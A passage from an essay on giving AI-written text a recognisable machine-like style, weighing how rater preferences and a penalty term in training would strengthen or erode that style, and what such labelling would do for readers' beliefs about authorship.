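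Little direct evidence supports the idea. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) reports a related experiment, which trained agents to move in ways that would help people infer their goals and tested this with 400 crowdworkers. But knowing an agent's goal is different from knowing that it is a machine.

Raters might also dislike the accent, and training could then remove it. Suppose 90% of a model's answers have the accent, which lowers their scores by 0.28 points, and the penalty strength β is 0.1, as in the earlier calculation. At the best balance between score and penalty, only about 35% of answers would have the accent. If every answer had it, the deduction would cancel out in comparisons, but any answer without it would have an advantage.

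Raters may not dislike a machine-like accent, though. In the preference datasets that Cheng and colleagues examined, people slightly favoured less humanlike answers. Developers could also avoid rewarding or penalising the accent, as Perez and Long suggest for claims about consciousness, or add it after training.

A recognisable style would in effect label every answer as machine-made. This would reduce false beliefs about who wrote them, but any reader who values human authors would still mark the answers down when comparing them with a person's. The style would also become a less reliable cue if people began to write that way themselves.
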